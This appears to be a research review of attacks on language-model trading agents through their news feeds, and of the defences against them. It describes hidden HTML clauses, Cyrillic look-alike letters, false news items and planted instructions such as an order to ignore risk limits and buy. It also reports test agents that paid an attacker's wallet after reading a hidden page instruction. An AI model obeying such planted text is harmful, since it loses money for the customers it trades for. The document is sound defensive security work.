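# Defending language-model trading agents against adversarial content in their information feeds

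## How trading agents read news, and who can write what they read

A trading agent is a system in which a language model reads market data and text and decides whether to buy, sell or hold a security, with or without a person approving the order. The text comes from an information feed of news articles, company filings, press releases and social media posts. Many people can add to this feed, and some have a reason to lie. Planted text is text that an attacker puts into the feed to change the agent's decision.

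Planted text moved markets before language models began trading. On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group, took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted one false tweet: "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value in the next three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Prices soon recovered, once it was clear that the tweet was false.

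A supervised trading desk had those three minutes to doubt the tweet. An agent that can trade without approval may have sent its order before anyone looks. The attack has also become cheaper. Wang and Saxena put the cost of generating a false news item at under one cent. The 2013 hackers needed a particular account that people already trusted, but an agent that reads the open web and social media also takes in text from unknown accounts. If many agents read the same feed under similar instructions, a single post can push all of them into the same trade.

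### One decision, step by step

To study such attacks, Wang and Saxena built a deliberately small agent, about 130 lines of Python with a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. It is a useful example because every step is visible.

A program first collects news, social media posts, company fundamentals and sometimes analyst commentary about the day's stocks. It scrapes the pages or takes a summary of them, and may keep only the top few headlines per stock per day. In the pipeline that Wang and Saxena assume, nothing at this stage checks whether an item is true.

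The program then matches each text to a stock, and this match can supply part of the text's meaning. Two of the false reports in the experiment referred only to "this company" or "the firm", and the agent applied them to whichever stock they were filed under. A real attacker doesn't control the filing and would have to name the company, but naming it made no difference to the result. The agent mostly ignored items that named some other company, so it did check which company a claim was about, but it had no way to check whether the claim was true.

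The prompt then gives the model the current price and a set of technical indicators, which summarize past prices and trading volume (moving averages, for example). It also includes the agent's current position, the money available and a hint about how aggressively to trade, followed by the collected news as free text. The prompt has fixed instructions to follow price trends and hold one position at a time. The model returns a short structured record with four fields: an action, a number of shares, a take-profit price at which the agent will sell to lock in a gain, and a stop-loss price at which it will sell to limit a loss. Software can turn this record directly into an order.

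In slightly simplified notation, the whole cycle is

*π*(*m*, *x*) = (*a*, *q*, *tp*, *sl*)

where *π* is the agent, *m* the market snapshot, *x* the text, *a* the action (buy, sell or hold), *q* the quantity, and *tp* and *sl* the exit prices. An attacker who plants an item *A* changes the input to *x* ⊕ *A*, meaning the genuine text joined with the planted text. Someone who can only post cannot touch *m*, which comes from market data. But *x* is one run of words, and any label in it about where a sentence came from is itself just more words. A poster can even make part of *x* look like *m*, by writing out invented indicator readings.

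Some systems use the language model only to score sentiment. The model reads a headline and returns a number for how good or bad the news is, and a separate formula combines that number with a price forecast to decide the trade. Planted text can push the score as far as its scale allows, but it can't specify a quantity or write an order. A single agent like the one above lacks this restriction because the same model call reads the news and chooses the trade.

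The third design is a pipeline of several agents, each a language model with its own role, that pass text to one another. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, a survey of 15 academic schemes, Wang and Saxena (2026) describe the usual roles as analysts, researchers, a manager and a trader. The most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. A pipeline gives more chances to catch a false report, but the trader may read only an analyst's summary and never see the anonymous post behind it. Such pipelines can take minutes per decision, so someone trading on fresh news is more likely to use the smaller agent, which answers in one call.

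### What retail brokers let an agent do

Brokers gave these systems access to customer accounts during 2026. Inskip (2026) tested 14 brokers for *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* and found that seven run their own server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models call outside tools. All seven servers launched that year.

Robinhood, a US brokerage app, let customers connect their own agents on 27 May. At launch Robinhood (2026) warned that an agent might place orders without the customer's direct input. The Information reported that by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers, they had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents and most were still experimenting. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) reported a figure of over 150,000 customers, about half a percent of that base. Neither count measures how much money the agents control. The company also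 announced a built-in agent that day, Robinhood Agents, which lets users choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Roberts (2026) described its eventual reach in the title *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, but Inskip found in early November that not every customer had it yet.

A setting determines whether a person sees each Robinhood order. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals as "turned on by default". Inskip found that this is true only for the built-in agent. For outside agents connected through MCP, approvals are off by default and the setting is still rolling out. An agent can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in a dedicated one. This is a firmer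 limit than approvals because it limits the damage to the money in that account. Inskip found no cap on order size and no way to restrict the agent to chosen stocks.

Robinhood also has little to do with what an outside agent reads. Its sample prompts include weighing news and social sentiment for and against a stock, and searching news and industry reports for little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Those companies are likely to have the fewest accurate reports to contradict a false one. The tools in the June version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* cover accounts, quotes and orders but don't fetch news, so an agent following those prompts had to get its reading elsewhere. Robinhood has since added filings and analyst ratings, but it states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents.

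Interactive Brokers has the opposite default. Its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes a standard connection in which the AI drafts an instruction and the client reviews and submits every order. An optional service, Autonomous Trading, lets the agent trade without approval of each order. It confines the agent to a partition that the client funds with cash, and it excludes borrowing, short selling and penny stocks. Inskip reports that the service launched on 21 October and that clients must first approve at least ten AI-drafted trades over two weeks. In late November the broker's own page still listed it as "planned" for clients of its US, Australian, Irish and Singaporean companies, so it is unclear how many people can use it. Revoking an agent's access does not cancel its pending orders, so revoking access is not enough for an emergency stop.

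Under Public.com's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the language model turns a customer's typed instructions into a set of transactions. Once the customer confirms them, they run on a schedule or when conditions hold, and Public does not alert the customer before a trade or ask for confirmation again. The conditions may depend on third-party news and data, which Public does not verify. This gives attackers a narrower opening than Robinhood's system does if the condition is a price, but perhaps not much narrower if it is a news event.

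Webull's hosted server and TradeStation are stricter and hold every order until the customer confirms it. That stops an agent from acting alone, but a customer who sees only a proposed sale of 50 shares doesn't learn about the post that prompted the sale.

### Who can write into the feed

Attacks differ in what the attacker must control to plant content, and far fewer people can mount the attacks that require more access.

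The least capable attacker can only post on X, Reddit or an investor forum, does not know the agent's model or instructions, and has no capital or broker. Wang and Saxena built their benchmark around this attacker. The attack can work because the agent has instructions to treat news as evidence and act on it, so it can follow all its rules and still be misled by a believable false report. In their tests, such reports changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, counting changes in any direction.

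Someone who publishes articles can do a little more than someone who writes posts. An article has room for detail and can imitate the look of a news outlet. Crawlers, the programs that gather web pages automatically, copy articles into collections that AI systems later search, and an article may stay there long after a post has scrolled out of view. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment in which articles written by a language model entered a crawled news collection and shifted the predictions of AI forecasters that searched it.

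To alter a genuine headline in transit, an attacker needs access to a system between the publisher and the agent, such as a news aggregator or the software that scrapes the pages. The attacker benefits because the altered item still carries the real outlet's name. Wang and Saxena describe a study in which Rizvani and colleagues altered one day of headlines by replacing letters with near-identical characters and adding clauses that a human reader would not see.

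The hackers in 2013 controlled a trusted account, so anyone who checked the sender of the AP tweet would have found the real Associated Press. Wang and Saxena exclude account takeovers from their experiments as a stronger attack than the one they measure, and they treat their results as a lower bound on what an attacker with a trusted account could achieve.

An insider at the firm that runs the agent has the most access and can attack without using the news, by editing the agent's instructions, its memory or its record of what it owns. Someone who has hijacked one of the agent's tools can do something similar, such as making the tool report a false balance. Both attacks fall outside the feed problem, because an agent cannot trade sensibly on false records however carefully it reads the news. The remedy is access control and ordinary software security. Agents often fetch news through tools,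 so a planted article returned by a search tool is still a feed problem, provided an attacker hasn't rewritten the tool itself.

### Naming the attacks and counting the errors

Prompt injection is planted text that gives the model instructions, such as a line hidden in a press release telling any model that reads it to disregard its risk limits and buy. Information injection is planted text that gives no instructions but makes false claims, which the agent then acts on as evidence. An example is a post falsely reporting that police arrested a company's chief executive overnight. The two need different defenses because a filter that looks for commands will find none in the arrest report.

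The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent's decision changes, so it depends on what the study counts as a change. Suppose an agent would hold a stock, and an attacker wants it to buy. In ten attacked runs, it buys six times, sells once and holds three times. The success rate is 70% if any change counts, but 60% if only a change to the decision the attacker wanted counts.

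Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or quantity as a successful attack. They reason that even an undirected change benefits someone. For example, a trader who has bet on a falling price profits if a false report makes agents sell. They exclude exit prices, which vary slightly between runs even without an attack, so an attack that only moved the stop-loss would count as a failure. To check that the changes they counted were not due to chance, they also ran the agent 150 times on clean text with the same slight randomness, and its decision never changed.

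A low rate under this definition can overstate how well an agent resists false reports. An agent that holds no assets and plans no trades may fully accept a false report of an arrest as true and still not trade, and the run then counts as a failed attack.

The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items, or of runs without an attack, that a defense wrongly blocks or alters. A filter that removes 2 of every 100 genuine headlines has a false-positive rate of 2%. On a feed of 1,000 genuine items a day, it would remove 20 stories, perhaps to stop a single planted one, and the lost stories may be the ones worth trading on. A filter that deleted everything would reduce the success rate of feed attacks to zero but leave the agent with no news. Wang and Saxena want studies to report attack success at a fixed false-positive rate, because genuine breaking news also has the named sources and urgent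 wording that make false news persuasive.

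## Hidden text and planted instructions, and how to keep them out

A person reading a news page sees letters, but a program receives character codes and web markup. An attacker can exploit this difference to give a trading agent a headline that looks genuine to a person checking it. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured how much such headlines could cost a trading system.

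They tested two alterations. The first swaps letters in a company's name for look-alikes from another alphabet. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look identical but have different character codes, so a model that matches headlines to stocks may not recognize the name, and the system then misses the story. The second leaves the visible headline unchanged but adds a short clause of bad news, inside markup that hides it in a web browser. The model that scores sentiment still reads the clause and may score good news as bad. Neither alteration contains an instruction, and the hidden clause is a form of information injection.

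The attacker in this study knows one stock that the system trades and can alter the headlines about it on a single day, either by writing an article or by intercepting one on its way to the system. They cannot change prices and do not know how the models work internally.

### One altered day in 14 months

The target was a system in which language models match headlines to stocks and score their sentiment, but do not choose the trades. It traded ten large US stocks in a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. Each day it gave every stock a score, in simplified notation

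*S* = *w*₁*d* + *w*₂*m*

where *d* is the price change that a separate forecasting model predicts for the next day, *m* is the average sentiment of the stock's headlines over the past seven days, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights that add up to one. The system bought when *S* rose above a fixed threshold, sold short when *S* fell below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise held cash. FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, supplied the sentiment scores, which run from −1 to 1.

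Without an attack, the system returned 19.2% over the period. A version that used only the price forecast returned 7.9%, so reading the news added about 11 percentage points.

Rizvani and colleagues then reran the simulation for every stock on every day it had at least one headline, altering only that stock's headlines on that day, for a total of roughly 8,000 runs. The letter swap made 5,957 of 6,012 headlines unrecognizable. It changed at least one decision in every run and lowered the final return by 3.7 points on average. The hidden clause reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines and lowered the return by an average of 3.2 points. An attacker who knew only that the system traded Nvidia caused an average loss of about $17,000 with the letter swap and $32,000 with the hidden clause.

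The worst loss was 17.7 points, which left a return of about 1.5%, less than the system would have earned if it had never read the news. A single day can do this much damage because the altered score stays in the average for a week, and because one changed trade changes the cash available for every later trade. Both attacks produced this same loss on the same stock and day (Tesla, 28 February 2024), so they probably disrupted the same profitable trade. An attacker could not have picked that day in advance, and altering Nvidia's headlines one day later would have raised the system's return by 4.6 points. The averages are therefore a better guide to the danger than the worst case, though they come from a single period of market history.

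The system made money in every run, so an operator who looked only at profits would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

### How much the choice of model matters

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other models, all from 2025 or earlier. Results for four of the ten models show the range. The changes in return are average sizes in percentage points, regardless of direction.

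| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched, before and after letter swap | Change in return, letter swap | Sentiment reversed by hidden text | Change in return, hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% → 0.9% | 4.5 | 65.6% | 3.2 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93.2% → 12.8% | 4.0 | 84.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% → 50.0% | 2.0 | 43.0% | 2.1 |
| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7% → 88.4% | 0.5 | 40.0% | 0.7 |

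FinGPT is a finance-specific model, while GPT-5 and o3 are general models from OpenAI. o3 resisted the letter swap because it recognized the Cyrillic characters and read them as the Latin ones. This cannot explain why o3 lost little from hidden text, which reversed its scores almost as often as it reversed GPT-5's. When hidden text affected o3, it also made o3 more confident in its scores, so discarding low-confidence scores would not have helped.

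The trading results for the nine added models also need caution because two of the reported figures may not be separate measurements. Under the letter swap, each model's share of affected days equals its drop in matching accuracy to the first decimal place. The FinBERT results are more reliable because they include run-by-run detail.

Taken at face value, the results also show that choosing a more robust model can mean lower returns. FinLLaMA, another finance-specific model, earned the most without an attack, at 19.5%, but an attacked day changed its return by about 3.9 points. Switching to o3 would give up 2.7 points of return to reduce the effect of an attack by about 3.4 points. The switch would raise returns on average only if the chance of such an attack over the 14 months were around 80% or higher. Cleaning the text before any model reads it costs far less than switching models.

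### Whether altered text can reach a real system

Many news pipelines do no such cleaning by default. Rizvani and colleagues checked four libraries for extracting text from web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio all kept hidden text, while newspaper3k removed some of it. None corrected look-alike letters. The trading platforms QuantConnect and OpenBB did little or no cleaning either, and Backtrader, a framework for simulating trading strategies, passed headlines to the user's code unfiltered. These tests used the default settings of mid-2025. The researchers reported the gaps to the platforms' maintainers that September, and the maintainers may have fixed some of them since.

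The researchers also invited 83 people who work in financial technology to take a survey, and 27 replied, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. About 70% said it is at least somewhat common for firms in their industry to use AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading. Twenty-four of the 27 found it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. This is weak evidence of danger, since the question was about plausibility and the sample was small and hand-picked.

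Sixteen of the 27 survey respondents said they use news prepared by data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv. Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside such a provider unlikely, though they don't know whether providers clean the text they pass on. Agents that scrape web pages themselves, as retail customers' agents often do, have no such intermediary and may be the most exposed.

### Planted instructions on the open web

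Attackers can hide prompt injections in the same places. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on two real campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found. In both, attackers pushed their own sites up the search rankings and hid instructions on the pages, either off-screen or in metadata that only machines read.

One site posed as documentation for a programming library. It contained instructions saying that AI agents had to buy a $3 license to fix an error, with payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler sent its own test agent to the site with 26 different models, and four made the payment. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the real DeBank site. Two models rated the fake site as legitimate, but only when they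 had no trusted reference for the real one.

Agents would have found these pages through a web search, not a news subscription. This route is relevant to trading agents because one that searches the web for background on a company reads the same kind of page. But the payments in Mascellino's report took place in Zscaler's tests, and the report names no real victim.

Losses by crypto agents need the same check. AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrencies and controlled a wallet, lost funds in 2025 after an attacker got into its control dashboard. Cleaning the agent's feed would not have prevented this failure of access control. Neither this incident nor the two web campaigns show a trading agent losing money because of an instruction planted in its news.

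Controlled tests show that the danger is still real. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated banking, travel and office tasks while some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that in tasks that took four tool calls, an instruction succeeded 61% of the time when it arrived with the first result, against 15% when it arrived with the second. The model rereads everything in its working memory before each step, so early text has more chances to take effect. A trading agent that keeps last week's posts in memory gives an attacker the same advantage.

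### Cleaning the characters and the page

In an invented example, an agent holds shares in a drug company called Northfield, and a news page carries the headline "Northfield wins approval for heart drug". An attacker with access to the page has replaced one letter in "Northfield" with a Cyrillic letter and added two pieces of hidden text: a clause mentioning collapsing sales and an instruction for any AI reader to sell.

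The first step is to save the page exactly as it arrived, with its address and the time, because cleaning destroys evidence that an investigator will need to work out what the attacker did. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors keep both the raw markup and a copy of the page as a reader would see it.

Next, a program repairs the characters. Standard Unicode normalization merges different encodings of the same character, but it treats Latin and Cyrillic letters as different characters, so the program also needs a table of look-alikes. Rizvani and colleagues built a cleaner of this kind that reversed their own substitutions. It stopped every letter-swap attack and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. The speed is good, but the success rate shows only that a table can undo the swaps listed in it.

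Attackers can use characters that are missing from the table, and some substitutions are hard to reverse safely. A vertical bar can stand in for a lowercase "l", for example, but replacing every bar would damage genuine headlines that use bars as separators. Another approach is to flag any word that mixes two alphabets. This would catch the altered "Northfield", but it would miss an altered XOM, the stock symbol of Exxon Mobil, because all three letters have Cyrillic lookalikes and an attacker can write the whole symbol in Cyrillic.

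Flagging suspicious characters is often better than correcting them silently. A stray Cyrillic letter in a US company's name has few innocent explanations, so the system can correct the letter and also hold the item for review.

The program then has to discard text that a human reader would not see. Deleting only the markup tags makes things worse, because it removes the command to hide the clause and leaves the hidden clause in the headline. For a feed that should contain plain headlines, the safest rule is to set aside any headline that contains markup. For full web pages, the program has to work out how the page would look in a browser and keep only the visible words.

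Attackers can hide text in so many ways that filtering will never catch all of it. A filter that looks for the usual "do not display" setting misses text in size zero or in almost the same color as the background. Reading the words from a screenshot of the page avoids some of these tricks, but Rizvani and colleagues cite research that found this method unreliable too. Comparing the raw text with the visible text can flag hidden content, but it will also raise false alarms because ordinary pages hide menus and other harmless material.

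If this stage works, it repairs the name in the Northfield headline and removes both hidden passages. It would not remove an instruction that the attacker had written in plain view, perhaps in the last paragraph of the article.

### Marking the text as data

The simplest defense against a visible instruction is to tell the model which text to distrust. Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, marks or encodes outside text and instructs the model to treat that text as information, not commands. A related method repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text, so the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

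Marking by itself works poorly. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that it reduced attack success only from 58% to 42%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Wen and colleagues found that attack success rose slightly, from 31% to 35%. Repeating the request cut attack success by about half in both studies, to 28% and 15% respectively. Both methods are worth using because they add almost no overhead, but neither stops a determined attacker. The model still reads the planted instruction and can still follow it.

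A stronger option is to have a second model remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads the text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built such a filter and gave it the user's task for context. With the filter, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 83% to 74%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 16% of attacks still succeeded, partly because it counts some harmless actions as successful attacks. The researchers take the perfect score on AgentDojo as a sign that its attacks are too weak.

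Filters of this kind also remove text the agent needs. When Wen and colleagues applied one to every piece of outside text in their own system, the share of tasks completed fell from 64% to 51%. The same could happen with financial news, since a genuine press release may tell shareholders to vote or return a form by a deadline, and a filter could mistake those sentences for planted instructions.

### Separating the reader from the trader

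Marking and filtering both rely on a model to resist or recognize an attack. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a two-model design that limits what a successful attack can do. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answers under labels such as $VAR1, and the privileged model can use a label without seeing the answer it stands for.

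For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email, the privileged model can request the summary and have the program display it from $VAR1 without reading the text itself. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the only model that reads it cannot delete anything.

This design has to change for a trading agent, because a model given only "$VAR1" cannot decide whether to buy or sell. The quarantined model has to pass on some of the content. The safest way is to have it fill in a form with fixed fields and pass only that form to the deciding model. Keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides and acts is called input isolation.

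In AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues built, the main agent has to declare which fields it wants back before it calls a tool. A separate worker model then reads the tool's output, fills in the fields and shuts down, so the raw text never enters the main agent's memory. If the worker tries to use a tool that could change something, such as sending a message, another model first checks whether the action fits the user's request.

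On AgentDojo, AgentSys reduced attack success from 31% to 0.8%. It completed 64% of tasks without an attack, about the same as an unprotected agent. The separation accounted for most of the reduction, since a version without the extra checks still held attack success to 2.2%, though it completed only 56% of tasks. The main drawback is that AgentSys processed about four times as much text as the unprotected agent, which raises computing bills and probably slows decisions.

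Wen and colleagues point out that a text field can still carry an attacker's words. A field for a person's name can hold a name followed by an instruction. AgentSys also accepts any answer in the right file format, without strictly checking each field's contents.

A trading firm can be stricter because it knows in advance what it wants from a headline. For Northfield, the form might have three fields: a stock from the agent's list of ten, an event from a list of twenty, and a sentiment score from one to five. Ordinary code rejects anything other than these 1,000 possible answers. An instruction to sell that survived the cleaning could still push the quarantined model into a wrong answer, such as a score of one for good news, but it could not tell the deciding model to ignore its limits because the form has no field for free text.

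This strictness loses detail. "Approved for patients who cannot take the standard treatment" might become just "drug approval", although the restriction could halve the expected sales. Adding a summary field would restore the detail but also let attackers pass instructions through it. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a compromise in which the reading model may send only short hints, within a length budget that the operator sets. A larger budget lets the agent finish more tasks but makes attacks easier, and the design has no formal guarantee of safety.

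The quarantined model should also receive as little information as possible. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the model receives a user's private notes together with an attacker's email, and the email causes it to copy the notes into its reply. A model that reads news should therefore not be given the agent's positions. It should also read one item at a time. The sentiment prompt that Rizvani and colleagues used scores a numbered list of headlines in one call, so an instruction inside one headline could change the scores of the others.

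### Tracking where each value came from

Even a clean form contains values that an attacker may have influenced. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a way to track these values. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes CaMeL's main parts as a plan written in a Python-like language, a special interpreter that runs the plan, and labels on every value.

Suppose a customer tells a trading agent to check the news on ten stocks and to sell half of any holding whose main drug has been rejected. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program, finishing its work before any part of the system reads an article. The program then fetches the news, sends each article to the quarantined model for classification, and places a sell order for half the holding if the answer is "drug rejection".

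The interpreter now runs the program line by line. It labels each value with its source and who may see it, and the labels carry over into anything computed from that value. A sentiment score taken from a web article, for example, keeps the article's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy. The policy might require that the account number and the size of an order come only from the customer's request or the broker's records. An instruction hidden in an article can't add an order because the program has no line for it, and it can't raise the order size because the policy would reject a size that came from an article.

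CaMeL stopped every attack when Wen and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. When there was no attack, however, it completed only 30% of tasks, compared with 64% for an unprotected agent. It also processed more than seven times as much text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite a published result in which CaMeL completed 54% of tasks with the stronger GPT-4o. The stronger model may account for part of the difference, because CaMeL depends on the privileged model writing a correct program in advance.

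CaMeL has more trouble with tasks that change along the way. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to revise their plans as they learn new things, and it completed none of the tasks. Researching a company often requires such revisions, since one article leads to the next. A fixed daily routine, such as scoring the headlines for ten known stocks, suits CaMeL much better.

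*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's protection also lacks a general mathematical proof, and describes cases where information leaks past the labels. FIDES, a similar system, combines hidden variables and quarantined models with stronger formal guarantees.

Systems like these can also ask a person to approve an action that the policy would otherwise block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore measure how much an agent can do without human help, as well as how many tasks it completes. This matters a lot in trading, where an agent that asks for approval whenever a news article influences an order may be safe but will often place the order too late.

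ROPE, Ma and colleagues' system, tries to keep this kind of protection without fixing the plan in advance. Before the task starts, a model that sees only the user's request and other trusted information sets a rule for each sensitive part of an action. A rule might say that the recipient of a payment must appear in the user's request or in a message from a person the user named. As the agent works, ordinary code records the source of each text the agent reads, using the platform's own records, such as a verified email address, and ignoring any claims in the text about its source. When the agent tries to act, the code checks each value against its rule and blocks the action if the value appears in no accepted source.

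On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 50% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, it completed 37% of tasks, compared with 47% for an unprotected agent and 18% for the next best secure system. Its rules can also block legitimate actions. In one task, a user asked the agent to pay a genuine electricity bill, but the account number for the payment appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because an attacker could have written that text.

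Simpler systems make the same trade-off between security and task completion. *CapLite* (2026), a design for small models, also checks the values in each action before allowing it. Removing the check raised task completion by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

Rules like ROPE's can protect several parts of a trading agent's order very well. They can require the stock to be on the customer's list, the account to be the customer's own, and the quantity to come from limits the customer set. A post promoting an unknown cryptocurrency then can't get the agent to buy it, however the attacker words the post.

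The choice between buying and selling is harder to protect. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still steer the agent's choice among values that the rules accept, and a trading agent's rules must accept both buying and selling. The CaMeL example has the same weakness. The stock and the size of the order come from trusted sources, but whether the program places the order depends on what an article says. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, because the untrusted text affects the result without appearing in it. A strict system would also label everything that happens as a result of the article as untrusted, and would block the sale. But blocking every such sale would stop the agent from reacting to the news, which is what the customer wanted it to do.

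A more workable rule limits what the agent can do in response to each kind of source. An item from an unknown website might be allowed to trigger further research but not an order, while a company filing could trigger both. No published test has measured how any of these systems affects trading decisions, so a firm that adopts one has to measure for itself how many trades it misses as a result.

### A false claim in a valid field

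Suppose the attacker uses none of these tricks and publishes an ordinary article that falsely reports that the regulator has rejected Northfield's heart drug. The letters are all Latin and every word is visible, so the cleaning stage has nothing to fix. Marking the article as data doesn't help, because the agent is supposed to use data as evidence. The quarantined model correctly fills in the form with Northfield, drug rejection and a score of one. The values are valid, and the order to sell half the holding uses the right account and quantity. The agent sells unless a rule stops unknown websites from triggering orders.

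The attacker only needed the agent to believe something false, but the defenses still limited the damage. The attacker could not make the agent sell the whole holding, trade a different stock or send money elsewhere.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) measured a version of this problem in 90 simulated workplace cases. In one, a buyer in a dispute is entitled to a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the authorized amount as $1,074.99. The agent is already supposed to issue a refund, so the attacker only has to change the number. An attack counted as successful if it caused the specific harm the researchers had defined in advance.

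In tests, a filter that removes suspicious instructions from what the agent reads cut attack success from 15% to 2.4% when the planted text told the agent what to do. When the text made a false statement about the current situation, the filter cut success only from 19% to 12%. CaMeL held attack success to about 1% in both cases, but it completed just 13% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95% for an unprotected agent.

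Those cases were easier than breaking news in one respect, because each had an official record that settled the question, such as the order record showing the correct refund, and the user had told the agent to rely on it. When an agent reads a report that a regulator has just rejected a drug, the official notice may not be out yet, and the agent has to decide whether to wait for it.

Zhang and colleagues also leave out false claims on subjects that a source has the authority to speak about. They classify these as misinformation, which ordinarily takes independent evidence to detect. For example, if a company lied in a press release about its own drug trial, the release would pass through every stage described here correctly labeled.

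## False news that reads like real news

The false report about Northfield's drug got through because it had no hidden text to remove and no instruction to ignore. Wang and Saxena measured how often such reports change a trade by having their small GPT-4o-mini agent make about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and Exxon Mobil.

Wang and Saxena wrote 62 short texts to plant in the agent's news. Twenty-five of these cover five techniques for misleading the agent, with five texts each. The other 37 imitate seven types of market news: company deals, management changes and insider trades, regulation, earnings, options trading, the wider economy, and general talk about a stock. They report results for 22 of the 37.

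### False information compared with planted instructions

In the main test, Wang and Saxena added each of the 25 technique texts to the day's genuine news for each stock and ran the agent ten times, for a total of 3,750 runs. They did the same with 20 prompt injections, for another 3,000 runs. Any change in the action or the number of shares counted as a successful attack.

| Planted text | Runs in which the decision changed |
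|---|---|
| A false fact, such as an arrest | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Several supposed sources that agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of indicators | 53% |
| A claim that opinion has turned, without facts | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| **All prompt injections** | **14%** |

The 14% includes texts designed to make the agent misuse tools, which it does not have. Without those texts, the prompt injection rate is 16%.

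Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's fixed goal. Acting on news furthers that goal, but obeying an order to ignore previous instructions does not.

A defender still has to worry about prompt injection. This test used generic instructions, and the worst the agent could do was return a bad trade. An attacker can do more harm through an agent with tools, and planted instructions succeeded more often against the undefended agents in the AgentDojo tests than they did here.

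One of the five techniques also makes the comparison less clear, because its texts present a few chosen indicators and instruct the agent to decide on those alone. Leaving it out would raise the average for false information to 64%, so that technique doesn't explain the gap.

The 62% may underestimate the effect in a real feed. In the main test, the planted item came after the genuine news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. Wang and Saxena ran a smaller test on three stocks with the 12 news-style texts that had worked best. When they removed the label and put the item first, like an ordinary headline, the share of changed decisions rose from 34% to 60%.

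However, all 3,750 runs in the main test used market data from one trading day, so they cover only 15 market situations, each repeated many times with different planted texts. The main test also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, although two larger OpenAI models changed their decisions in over 40% of a smaller set of tests.

### What the agent was about to do

The stock mattered more than the technique. False information changed 34% of decisions about Microsoft and 87% of those about Amazon.

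Much of this difference seems to come from what the agent would have done without an attack. It planned to hold (make no trade) on ten of the stocks and to buy the other five. False information changed 68% of the hold decisions and 48% of the buy decisions.

Invented indicators changed 91% of the agent's hold decisions, because they gave it a reason to trade where it had none. They changed only 12% of its buy decisions, but this is weak evidence of resistance. The invented readings were of the kind that favors buying, so an agent that fully believed them would still have bought. False facts changed 69% of hold decisions and every buy decision.

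Each stock had only one planned action on that day, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the plan from that of the company. Microsoft was the hardest stock to attack even though the planned action was to hold it.

Across five stocks, attacks changed 70% of the agent's decisions when it was told to trade aggressively and 28% when it was told to trade conservatively. The whole improvement came from the three stocks that the agent planned to hold, where no attack succeeded in conservative mode. On the two stocks it planned to buy, attacks still succeeded 70% of the time.

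The experiment doesn't show whether false news can change the agent's decisions about stocks it already owns. Wang and Saxena tested five such stocks, and no planted text changed a decision. But the agent planned to sell anything it held even without an attack, so false bad news could not change its decision. They attribute the 0% result to their scoring and don't treat it as a sign of safety.

### Which stories worked

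The type of news made a large difference too. False reports about regulation and law changed 67% of decisions, those about management or insider trades changed 64%, and general talk about a stock changed 26%. Individual texts varied widely around these averages. Among the regulatory texts, a rumor about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed 29%.

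False good news changed more decisions than false bad news in every matched pair. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, compared with 22% for a false report of weak earnings. This is probably again because an agent with no shares can buy on good news but has nothing to sell on bad news.

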